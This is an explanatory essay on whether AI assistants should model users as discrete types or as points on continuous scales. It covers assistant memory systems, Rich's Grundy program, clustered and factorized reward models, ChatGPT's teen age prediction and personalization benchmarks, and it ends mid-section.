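# Should AI assistants model users as discrete types or continuous individuals?

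## What a user model is and what the two options are

A user model is whatever a system stores or infers about a user and uses to change its behaviour towards them. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that recommended novels by sorting readers into stereotypes. Online shops, film services and tutoring programs have since built user models, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now build them too. Their designers can represent a person in two basic ways. They can assign each user to one of a few types, or place each user at a separate point on several continuous scales.

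Suppose someone pastes their blood test results into an assistant and asks it to explain them. A doctor looking at their own results wants the abnormal values and the likely causes, without being told what haemoglobin is. A patient who has never read a lab report needs that explained first. Someone with long-standing kidney disease mostly wants to know whether their creatinine has changed since the last test, because a value the lab flags as high may be normal for them. To answer the same request well in each case, the assistant has to assume something about how much the sender knows, which conditions they have, how much detail they can use and how worried they are. An assistant with no information about the sender still makes assumptions, since its default answer will suit some of these people better than others.

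*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a similar pair of users, a medical professional and a patient trying to understand a diagnosis, and adds that the same person wants different answers when short of time. So the assistant needs to know both about the person and about circumstances that apply only at the moment.

### Where a user model sits

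The easiest user models to inspect consist of ordinary text. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. The system wrote these notes during a conversation, mostly when it received a strong cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats. The 2026 version uses that process to combine many conversations into one body of memory and revise it as time passes, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. The memory can also draw on files, connected apps such as Gmail and the user's written instructions, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. Some users can still switch back to the list of notes.

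Claude's memory is a set of separate topics that the user can open, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google's Gemini relies more on looking things up. When a question calls for it, the model searches the user's email, photos and past chats, then adds the relevant pieces to the text it works from, according to Venkatachary (2026) in *Building Personal Intelligence*. Users choose which apps to connect. The rollout excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*.

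In the blood test example, Claude's memory would not normally carry the kidney disease into a new chat, because Claude does not store health topics unless the user switches that on. ChatGPT's memory might, since OpenAI tells users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory. Google says it wants Gemini to make no unprompted assumptions about health, but to discuss health data when the user asks.

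*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user, though the researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store" and would have missed other phrasings. The study found psychological information in 52% of the entries, for instance that a user feared failure when making career decisions. The data predate the 2026 redesign.

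In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, had them chat with every assistant without asking it to remember anything, and then tested what it had kept. ChatGPT had stored 81% of the attributes, Microsoft's Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. Asking about attributes one at a time revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more than the memory page that users can open, although Claude showed no such gap. Two invented people are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable. Still, the gap was at least 30 points for three of the five assistants, and users of those three who check only the memory page will miss much of their user model.

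A language model can also adapt to someone without stored notes. As it processes a conversation, its internal state (the numbers inside the network) may carry an estimate of who is writing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" only for inferences of this kind. In one of its tests, researchers wrote a message from an invented user who liked the gym and heavy weights, had a model fill in that user's gender in a Wikipedia-style fact box, and traced the neurons that contributed to the answer.

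Showing that such an estimate exists is harder than early results suggested. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal state as input, on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B model. The probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same four attributes from counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations, without using a language model. This worked almost as well, with 98% accuracy for age (the same as the probes) and 92% for gender (compared with 94%). The probes may therefore have detected only the wording of the conversations, so it remains unclear whether the model also has an estimate of its user.

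The probes in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) generally did better than both random guessing and always guessing the most common group, at least in some later layers of two small models. But both baselines are easier to beat than one based on the user's wording, so the same doubt applies. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to state the user's demographics directly, it mostly did no better than always guessing the most common group.

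Experiments that change one detail at a time are more convincing. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) varied demographic details irrelevant to the task and found that the models' internal estimate of the user's expertise shifted. Race and gender changed only this internal estimate, while socioeconomic status also changed the reading level of the answers. Someone who mentioned their income could therefore get a simpler or harder explanation of their blood test. These estimates are guesses, and *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), which presents a method for extracting them, warns that they can be inaccurate or stereotyped.

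### Reward models and the single shared model

Training can also introduce a user model. Developers collect preference comparisons, each recording which of two responses a user preferred. They use these to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is, and then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry rule, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same request, then

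P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1.4 gives about 80%, and a difference of −1.4 gives about 20%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

In the standard set-up, the score depends on the request and the response but not on who is asking. This single shared model of preferences is the baseline for all personalization. Gârbacea objects that it serves an "average user" whom few real people resemble. In one of Gârbacea's examples, 60% of annotators (the people who make the comparisons) prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A shared model fits this split by scoring direct answers about 0.4 higher, and the assistant learns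 to be direct with everybody.

Gârbacea also writes that a shared model cannot distinguish agreement among annotators from an even split. That seems too strong under the Bradley–Terry rule, because unanimous annotators push the difference up and evenly split ones hold it near zero. But a difference of 0.4 could come from either a population in which each person picks the direct answer six times in ten or one in which six people in ten always pick it and the other four never do. Personalization would help a great deal in the second population but not at all in the first. To tell them apart, developers need several comparisons from each person and a record of who made which.

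### Types and user vectors

To personalize the score, developers make it depend on the user as well as the request and the response. The two options differ in which values the user variable can take.

A system that models users as types assigns each user to one of K groups, where K is small, and treats all members of a group alike. Clusters, personas and segments are all types in this sense. The variable takes one of K values, so the system in effect keeps K scoring functions and looks up which one applies.

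Under the continuous view, the variable is a user vector of real numbers, v = (v₁, …, v_d), which places one person on d scales. The scales might have plain meanings, such as medical knowledge or preference for detail, or they might be whatever dimensions proved useful in training.

This example uses invented numbers to compare a technical and a plain answer to the blood test request. A model with two types, experts and laypeople, might give the technical answer a lead of 1.4 for experts and −1.4 for laypeople, which means a predicted 80% of experts and 20% of laypeople would choose it. A continuous model might place users on a single scale of medical knowledge from −1 to 1 and set the lead at 1.4 times the user's position. The two models give the same predictions for people at the ends of the scale. For a veterinary nurse at 0.5, the continuous model gives a lead of 0.7 and a 67% chance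 of choosing the technical answer. The two-type model gives either 80% or 20%, unless it uses membership weights that count the nurse as partly each type.

The two options are closely related mathematically. A types model with K = 1 is the single shared model, and one with as many types as users gives each person their own type. Assigning users to types is equivalent to restricting their user vectors to K possible points, so a sufficiently flexible continuous model can express anything a types model can. However, the continuous model is harder to estimate, because the system has to work out d numbers for each person instead of picking one of K labels.

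### Two contrasts and three questions

Arguments about personalization often treat two distinctions as one. The distinction between discrete and continuous is about the values a user model can take, while the distinction between group and individual is about whether the information describes the user or a group they belong to. User models exist in all four combinations.

| | About a group | About one person |
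|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A type, such as "layperson" | A list of remembered facts, such as "has kidney disease" |
| Continuous | A group average, such as the mean medical knowledge of nurses | A user vector |

The written memories of ChatGPT and Claude are discrete yet individual (top right), so they fit neither option neatly. Using them can still require generalizing about groups. If the memory records that a user is a nurse, the assistant needs an assumption about nurses in general to conclude that this user wants a technical answer. Individual information can also mislead the assistant. Venkatachary's list of known problems with Gemini includes taking a user for a heavy metal fan because the user bought concert tickets for a brother, and planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee.

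The choice between types and continuous scales also involves three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the population really divides into types, which psychologists have methods for testing. The second is which model predicts best from limited data, and the answer can depend on how many comparisons the system has from each user. The third is how a person ought to be treated, which is a moral question.

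Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Types can be useful even where none exist in nature. Foot length varies continuously, but shops do well selling shoes in a dozen or so sizes. A model that predicts preferences more accurately can also treat some users unfairly. An assistant that simplified its medical explanations for everyone who mentioned a low income might match its readers' average preferences slightly better than one that ignored income, but a well-read user on a low income could fairly complain.

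A system can also make a continuous inference about a user but act on it discretely. To decide who gets teenage protections in ChatGPT, OpenAI combines signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, their stated age and, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the general topics they talk about. A classifier of this sort normally produces a probability, but the account gets either the adult experience or ChatGPT for Teens. An adult whom the system narrowly misjudges therefore gets the same protections as an obvious fourteen-year-old.

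ChatGPT's style controls are also coarse, though the user chooses them and the system infers nothing. OpenAI offers a default personality and six named alternatives, and its *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lets users set traits such as warmth to More, Default or Less, which divides a continuous scale into three steps. When a system has only a few settings, a more precise estimate of the user changes the outcome only if it leads to a different setting. But a written explanation of a blood test can be slightly more or less technical, so even a small improvement in the estimate can change the answer.

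## The case for sorting users into types

An assistant has almost no information about a first-time user, but it still has to write its first answer for some kind of reader. If one or two clues show which group the person resembles, the assistant can use what its developers already know about that group. Supporters of types also argue that people can read a label such as "layperson" and object to it, and that a company offering five versions of an assistant can test all five before release.

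### Grundy

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) compares Grundy's job to that of a librarian choosing a weekend novel for a stranger. The librarian notes the stranger's rough age and education, asks a question or two and starts suggesting books. Rich wanted Grundy to need similarly little information, because long questionnaires annoy people and psychologists had found that people describe themselves unreliably.

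Grundy described each user by a set of facets, such as piety, education, taste for romance and tolerance for violence. The simple facets ran from −5 to 5, and each value had a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. A stereotype was a set of these values. The one for sports fans put the taste for thrills at 5 with a rating of 700 and the taste for romance at −5 with a rating of 500, and left piety blank.

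Triggers connected clues to stereotypes. Grundy began by asking for the user's name and a few words of self-description. The name John triggered the stereotype for men. If users said they never watched television, that triggered another stereotype, which predicted an educated and serious reader. That trigger had a rating of only 800, because the person might be unable to afford a television. One stereotype could also trigger another. For example, "scientist" triggered "educated person". Every new user started with a stereotype called ANY-PERSON, which held middling values with ratings so low that any specific information replaced them.

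Most users fitted several stereotypes, and the predictions could clash. For numerical facets Grundy averaged them, weighting each by its rating. The feminist stereotype put piety at −5 with a rating of 800. Suppose a second stereotype put it at 1 with a rating of 400 (this one is made up). The user's piety would then be

(−5 × 800 + 1 × 400) / (800 + 400) = −3

In a sample profile that Rich printed, the stereotypes for women, feminists and intellectuals together gave a piety value of −3, with a low rating of 423 because they conflicted. The profile also listed the stereotypes behind each value, so readers could see where a guess came from.

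To recommend a book, Grundy picked at random one facet on which the user had a strong and fairly certain value, gathered the books that matched it, and compared each book with the user on every facet. It then described the best match by the features the user should like. In one dialogue, Grundy suggested a novel about a young woman who backs out of becoming a nun to a man who had called himself Jewish. When he turned it down, Grundy asked about its reasons for the choice, starting with the least certain, until he said that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God. It corrected that value and suggested Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, which appealed to him.

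What Grundy learned from one user also changed its stereotypes. Each relevant value moved slightly towards the one the user had revealed:

new value = (c × old value + observed value) / (c + 1)

Rich made the constant c large so that no single reader could shift a stereotype far. With c = 9, for example, an old value of 5 and an observed value of 0 give a new value of 4.5. A correct prediction raised the stereotype's rating and a wrong one lowered it. Grundy also adjusted the triggers, because a wrong prediction could mean either that the stereotype was wrong or that the user had never belonged in it.

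Rich then watched 23 people use the program, which had 90 stereotypes by the end. The stereotype for men started with high values for liking fast pace and suspense in books, and both fell considerably. Rich had written it for adult American men in general, but the men who used the program were intellectuals who also enjoyed philosophical novels and classics.

The users judged 102 of Grundy's suggestions good and 39 bad, a success rate of 72%. When the program ignored the user model and picked books at random, they judged 54 good and 60 bad, or 47%. Part of this gap may come from how the books were described, because Grundy also used the user model to choose which features of a book to mention, whereas the random suggestions came with random features. A "good" suggestion was also only one that the user thought they might like. A list of novels that most people enjoy, which is roughly what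 a single shared model would produce, would have been a harder baseline to beat than random choice. The trial is decent evidence that Grundy's user models contained real information about readers, but it doesn't show how much they would add to such a list.

Rich also reported that ten users fitted at least one stereotype that predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were interested. The tenth fitted three of these stereotypes (scientist, artist and contemplative) but said he was definitely not interested. Rich took this as a reminder that a stereotype is "an expression of a tendency and not an absolute truth".

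Grundy was less rigid than a pure types model. Its stereotypes overlapped, and it corrected individual values as it went along, so two feminists could end up with different profiles. *Building and Exploiting User Models* (Rich, 1979), a shorter companion paper, describes stereotypes as a quick way to an "initial approximation". A pure types model never refines that approximation.

### How much a few choices reveal

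The blood test example shows why sorting users into types takes so little data. Suppose half of all users are experts, who choose the technical answer 80% of the time, and half are laypeople, who choose it 20% of the time, as before. A new user chooses between a technical and a plain answer three times and picks the technical one each time. An expert would do this with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and a layperson with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Because the two types are equally common, the odds that the user is an expert are 0.512 to 0.008, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.5%. Each technical choice multiplies the odds by four, and each plain choice divides them by four.

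Sorting users into types helps mostly with questions that the user has not yet faced. If a user has chosen technical language three times, as earlier experts did, and those experts also wanted reference ranges and disliked reassurance, the assistant can include the ranges and leave out the reassurance. A system that learned about each person entirely separately would know only that this user likes technical language.

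But the figure of 64 to 1 holds only if the three choices are independent once the type is known. Three questions that an anxious user sends about the same test result on the same evening are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Grundy's three wrong stereotypes probably had a similar problem, because the traits that make someone look like a scientist may also make them look contemplative.

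The calculation also assumes that everyone is one of the two types. Someone with no preference, who picks at random, will give three matching answers one time in four. The model will then assign a 98.5% probability to a type that does not fit.

### Clustered reward models

Rich wrote Grundy's first stereotypes by hand, with almost no data. Rich suggested that a program with enough users could find new ones by looking for patterns, but Grundy had too few users to try this. Developers can now do something like it with preference comparisons. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the usual reason for grouping users. A separate reward model for each user would be impractical, and a single model for everybody would serve them poorly, so the method divides users into K clusters and trains one reward model for each cluster.

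There is an obvious circularity here. The developers need the groups to train the models, but they need the models to find the groups. The standard solution is to guess and then alternate:

1. Choose K and put each user in a provisional cluster, at random if need be.
2. Fit one reward model to each cluster, using the comparisons of all its members together.
3. For each user, calculate how probable each of the K models makes that user's recorded choices, and move the user to the cluster whose model does best.
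4. Refit the models to the new clusters, and repeat until hardly anyone moves.

Suppose a user has made three comparisons. Cluster A's model assigned probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 to the responses the user preferred, for a product of 0.336. Cluster B's model assigned them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, for a product of 0.06. The user goes into cluster A, which has the higher product. This is the same calculation as in the blood test example, except that the 80% and 20% in that example were known in advance, while the program has to learn the corresponding numbers as it runs.

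Each step either improves the fit to the recorded choices or leaves it unchanged, so the process converges. An unlucky first guess can lead to a poor grouping, so developers often run the process from several starting points and keep the best result.

Pooling comparisons across similar users reduces the data the method needs from each one. If 1,000 users make ten comparisons each and fall into five equal clusters, each reward model trains on 2,000 comparisons, where a model for one person would have only ten. Adding a new user also takes little work, because the reward models stay fixed and the system only has to determine which of the five fits that user best.

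Clusters found in this way are harder to interpret than Grundy's stereotypes because they have no names. Someone has to look at what a cluster's members preferred and describe them, for example as people who like caveats, and that description may be wrong. But five clusters are few enough for a person to study each one.

### Fewer versions to test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, argue for clusters partly because someone has to check the finished product. One of their examples is the powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps people with weak legs walk. US rules for medical exoskeletons require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer whose device learned a different way of moving for each wearer would have a great deal to validate. Sorting wearers into K clusters reduces this to K ways of moving,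 and the manufacturer can choose a smaller K where regulators are stricter.

Sorting users into types also reduces the testing a chatbot needs. Running 4,000 test prompts on five versions of an assistant, one for each type, takes 20,000 runs, while running them on a million individual versions takes four billion. A developer could test a sample of the million, but might miss a version that behaves badly. The actual saving is smaller than these figures suggest, though, because stored memories and earlier messages can change the answers even when everyone uses the same version.

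PREC, the method of Kim and colleagues, works from short clips of movement that each user marks as good or bad. It first ignores the marks and trains a network on everybody's clips to predict how the body will move next. All clusters share the description of movement that this network learns, so each cluster needs only a small reward model of its own. PREC then alternates between assigning users to clusters and fitting the reward models, as above, except that each user also counts, at 5% of full weight, towards the clusters they do not belong to. Otherwise a cluster with two or three members could get a reward model that fits only their quirks. Finally, PREC trains one way of moving for each cluster.

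The tests used thirty scripted users instead of people, and they judged simulated movement instead of language. The users rated clips of four simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each user gave its own weights to three qualities (for the hopper, energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait) and rated a clip as good if its weighted score was above 0.5. With 50 or 100 ratings per user, PREC with three or five clusters achieved higher average satisfaction on all four bodies than a single policy for everyone, a separate model for each user, and two methods that learn a user vector. It also achieved the highest satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users. The ranking largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the ratings.

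On the hopper, PREC was well ahead on average satisfaction when each user supplied 10 to 50 marks, although the single policy did about as well as any method for the worst-off users. But at 500 marks per user, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. It is hard to say which case a chatbot resembles. Few people will rate 500 answers, but an assistant that can learn from ordinary conversation may soon have an equivalent amount of data.

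Kim and colleagues leave the study of real human preferences to future work. Until someone does it, their results give only a weak reason to expect clusters to help chatbots when data are scarce.

### Age limits

Sometimes a rule has already divided people into types, so developers do not need to discover the groups. For example, an assistant that gives minors extra protection has to decide whether each user is under 18.

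OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) set out a plan to estimate which ChatGPT users are minors and move them to a restricted version, but warned that even the most advanced systems "will sometimes struggle to predict age". The rollout began in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, has since August automatically been given a version with stronger safeguards around topics such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. This version also guides students who want a quick homework answer to work it out step by step. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that the launch covered free and paid personal accounts worldwide, with Australia following in September.

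When the system is unsure of a user's age, OpenAI defaults to the safer teen version. This makes sense if missing a minor is worse than restricting an adult. Suppose it is nine times as bad, and let p be the probability that the user is a minor. The teen version is then the better choice when 9p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 10%. On these assumptions, the system should restrict someone who is 85% likely to be an adult.

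A cautious threshold like this misclassifies many adults as minors. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. That was while OpenAI was planning a mode with erotic content, which it later delayed. If minors hold 10% of accounts, and the system finds 88% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults, about a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. The 10% and 5% figures are guesses. Adults have been placed in the teen version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes their worry that proving their age would invade their privacy.

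OpenAI's help page explains how adults wrongly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT can leave it. The system can move an account there even if the user gave an adult date of birth or had been using the adult version for some time. In the second case, OpenAI emails the user, who can then prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting the user's age. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that a teenager whom ChatGPT moves to the adult version too soon can select "I'm under 18" and go through the same check.

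This remedy works because official records show a person's age. No such record shows whether someone is a layperson or likes caveats, so the best way to correct those types is probably to show users the label and let them change it.

ChatGPT for Teens also supports the argument about testing. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that an institute at the nonprofit Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some safeguards worked, but testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for as long as an hour without triggering an alert to the linked parent account. Because teenagers get broadly the same version, failures on a few test accounts suggest a risk to all of them. If the assistant adapted differently to each teenager, it would be much less clear whether the results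 applied to others. OpenAI has also added tests for under-18s to its system cards, which report how its models perform in safety tests.

### Arbitrary boundaries

The main objection to types is that their boundaries are often arbitrary. ChatGPT for Teens treats a thirteen-year-old and a seventeen-year-old the same, but treats the seventeen-year-old differently from an eighteen-year-old classmate who may be almost identical. A user near a boundary can also cross it without having changed, whenever the system revises its estimate.

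Supporters of types can accept all this and still argue that types, like shoe sizes, only have to be useful. In the tests of PREC, Kim and colleagues described their scripted users by continuous weights and chose the number of clusters themselves, yet the clusters still beat the alternatives when data were scarce.

Sorting users into types can make answers fit them better even when the types are arbitrary. Suppose that users are spread evenly along a scale of medical knowledge from −1 to 1, and that the ideal answer for each user matches their position. If everyone gets the answer designed for the middle of the scale, the average user is 0.5 away from their ideal. Splitting the scale into two equal types, and designing an answer for the midpoint of each, reduces the average distance to 0.25. Five types reduce it to 0.1, which removes four fifths of the original mismatch even though the types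 have no basis in psychology. Whether people really fall into types therefore matters less here than one might expect.

A type that is useful for one purpose may be useless for another. A cluster of people who like caveats, for example, may include both doctors and patients, so a developer should not use it to guess medical knowledge. An assumption about a group can also be unfair to its members even when it is accurate on average. Many readers today would object to a program that inferred a tolerance for violence from the name John.

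The number of types also grows quickly when people differ in several unrelated ways. One scale with five levels needs five types, but four such scales need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. Nobody will carefully read and test 625 versions of an assistant, and most of the groups would have too few members to learn from. The case for types is therefore strongest where one or two differences matter far more than the rest, or where preferences are correlated closely enough that a few groups cover most people.

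## The case for modelling each user on continuous scales

*Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) argues that a program should start with a general guess about a user, as Grundy did with stereotypes, and keep revising it until it describes that one person. Supporters of continuous scales add that people differ in many ways at once, and mostly by degree, so a few groups will describe most people badly.

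### The typical user

Rich objected that designing machines around an average person, as engineers traditionally did, treats users as if they were all alike. For example, a designer working this way might use measurements of how quickly people can hit a target to decide how large to make a button. Makers of physical devices often have little choice, but a program can draw letters at whatever size each reader asks for.

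Users' needs can also conflict. One study that Rich cites suggested giving expert users of a text editor commands with few keystrokes, while another suggested giving beginners full English words. Sorting users into experts and beginners would resolve this conflict, so the conflict is an argument against using one model for all users but not against using types.

Rich was also building a help program for Scribe, a document formatting system. The program rated each concept on two scales, one for how much knowledge of Scribe it required and one for how much knowledge of computers. It needed both because a programmer new to Scribe could follow an explanation that a typist with years of Scribe experience could not. The program estimated the user's level on each scale from their questions. People often mention concepts simpler than the hardest ones they understand, but rarely mention concepts they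 don't understand, so the program started at the level of the first concepts a user mentioned and moved up if harder ones appeared. Rich conceded that this assumes everyone learns the concepts in the same order, which is "almost certainly unjustified".

Such a user model consists mostly of guesses, so Rich wanted every program to store a rating and reasons for each guess, as Grundy did, and never to treat the model as finished.

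Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a single shared reward model, fitted to annotators' choices, predicts for every user the share of annotators who chose each response. Suppose 80% of people always choose the technical explanation of a blood test and 20% always choose the plain one. The model gives everyone an 80% chance of choosing the technical one, which is wrong by 20 percentage points for the majority and 80 for the minority. If the majority grows to 90%, the error for the minority grows to 90 points.

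### How a factorized reward model works

A factorized reward model divides the score of a response into a part that all users share and a part that belongs to one user. The shared part is a neural network that reads the request and the response and produces a short list of numbers, the response's features. These might measure technical detail or reassurance. The user vector lists how much one person values each feature. The score is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

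s(user, response) = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_d f_d

In an example with invented numbers, the technical answer has 0.9 for technical detail and 0.1 for reassurance, and the plain answer has 0.2 and 0.8. A calm doctor with the vector (2, 0) gives them scores of 1.8 and 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that lead of 1.4 means the doctor has an 80% chance of choosing the technical answer. A doctor who is worried about the results might have the vector (2, 3). The scores are then 2.1 and 2.8, and the chance of choosing the technical answer falls to 33%. A system with one type for experts would make the same prediction for both doctors.

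Developers start out knowing neither the features nor the vectors. They have a large table of choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and most of it is empty. To fill it in, they assume that a few dimensions explain most of the differences between users. A table with 1,000 users and 10,000 pairs has ten million cells, but with six features it takes only (1,000 + 10,000) × 6 = 66,000 numbers to predict them all. Recommender systems have long used the same idea. The procedure for an assistant has three steps:

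1. Collect comparisons from many users and record who made each one.
2. Adjust the network and the users' vectors together, so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible.
3. For a new user, keep the network fixed, collect a few comparisons and adjust only that person's vector.

The last step takes little data because the network has already learned how responses differ. The system only has to estimate a few numbers for the new user, which it can do with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

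### LoRe, PReF and variational preference learning

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank reward modelling, in which each user's score is a weighted average of several shared scoring functions. The user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. They resemble membership weights, and a user with all their weight on one function would in effect belong to a type. But LoRe learns the functions from data, and a user can fall anywhere between them. Bose and colleagues present it as an alternative to predefined groups, which they say can overlook differences within each group.

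This restriction also partly answers the argument that types are easier to test. If every shared function scores a dangerous answer below a refusal, every weighted average of those functions does too. Developers could check each such pair of responses against, say, six functions instead of a million user vectors. They would still have to test the assistant itself, because correct scores do not guarantee that it will behave well.

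*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which allows any numbers in a user's vector, including negative ones. One dimension can run from people who dislike formality to people who like it, whereas LoRe needs separate functions for the two tastes. This freedom makes training less stable. For example, doubling every user vector and halving every feature leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the values can drift to extremes. Shenfeld and colleagues deal with this by starting from a rough factorization of the table of choices and penalizing large user vectors. When they left out either step, the results varied more between training runs.

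*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a different way to handle new users. An encoder network reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over the user vector, which amounts to a best guess and a margin of error for each number. The reward model then scores a response using a vector drawn from this distribution. Because it does not use a dot product, the model can represent more complicated preferences, such as wanting reassurance only when both worried and new to the subject, but it is also harder to work out what each number in the vector does.

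The encoder may also make poor use of extra answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated users, measuring how often each user preferred a personalized response to the original model's response. With variational preference learning, the rate was 78% after five answers from the user, 80% after ten and 80% after twenty. With PReF, it was 77%, 83% and 85%.

Many of the simulated users in this research belonged to discrete types. Poddar and colleagues tested their method on language data with two or four kinds of user, such as one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest response. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' datasets, every user had exactly two traits from a fixed list. Success in these tests shows that a continuous model can find types where they exist, but it gives much less evidence of how well the model would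 describe people who differ by degree.

### What cutting a scale into groups loses

Suppose medical knowledge follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A median split divides users into a lower half, whose average is −0.80, and an upper half, whose average is 0.80. If the assistant treats everyone as average for their half, it captures 0.80² = 0.64 of the original variance of 1. It ignores the other 36%, which comes from differences within each half.

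Four equal groups have averages of about −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. They keep

(1.27² + 0.32²) / 2 = 0.86

or 86% of the variance. For a single trait, this is a modest loss.

The number of types needed grows quickly with the number of traits that matter. If users differ in five independent traits, keeping 64% of the variance in each takes 2⁵ = 32 types, and keeping 86% takes 4⁵ = 1,024. A user vector needs only five numbers per person and doesn't round them.

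A developer could instead give each user five separate labels, each from one to four. That avoids the 1,024 types, but the five labels together form a coarse user vector.

These figures assume that the system knows each person's traits exactly. In practice it has to estimate them, and with little data the errors can easily exceed the 14% lost by using four groups. Types have the same problem, because the system assigns people to groups using the same uncertain answers. Far fewer than 1,024 types would also be enough if the traits were strongly correlated.

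### How much individuals differ from the average

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure how well an average represents real chatbot users. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Of the 13,383 users in the dataset, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. These users had each asked an average of 59 different questions, and the votes covered 20 models.

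The researchers ranked the models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. When they calculated the rankings with the Bradley–Terry rule, the average correlation was only 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation near or below zero. The average was 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts both competitors' ratings after each contest.

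Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people. But much of the disagreement between individual rankings and the overall one could be noise, because each user casts few votes on each model. If a user casts 59 votes on 20 models, each model appears in about six of them, and if a user casts 25, each model appears in two or three.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose all users have identical preferences, and the models' true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (this figure is a guess). Six votes measure a win rate with a standard error of about 20 points. The win rates seen by one user would then correlate with the true ones at about

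0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.6

With two or three votes per model, the figure drops to about 0.4. So even users who agreed completely could produce correlations close to the Elo result.

The gap between the two methods' correlations also suggests noise. Both methods used the same votes, so differences in taste cannot explain why one correlation is ten times the other. Bradley–Terry estimates become unstable when votes are this scarce. A model that won its only two votes gets an infinite score unless the software limits it, while Elo raises its score by a few dozen points.

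Gârbacea and colleagues interpret the gap differently. They think Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo smooths these towards the overall ranking. However, they calculated each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, so nothing in the calculation pulls the ratings towards other people's opinions. A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than with other users' votes.

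The study does contain some evidence of stable differences. Compared with predicting the average, using the topics and writing style of a user's questions to predict that user's ratings reduced error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. But the researchers measured this on 18 users and chose the design of their prediction models using the same 18, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they are. Their practical proposal also returns to types, with separate rankings for different kinds of user, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language.

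Descriptions of types may also understate how much people vary. Researchers often simulate users by persona prompting, which means telling a model to judge responses as a particular sort of person would. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,000 of these personas with 1,000 simulated users, each built as a random weighted average of ten existing reward models. Both groups chose among eight good responses to each prompt.

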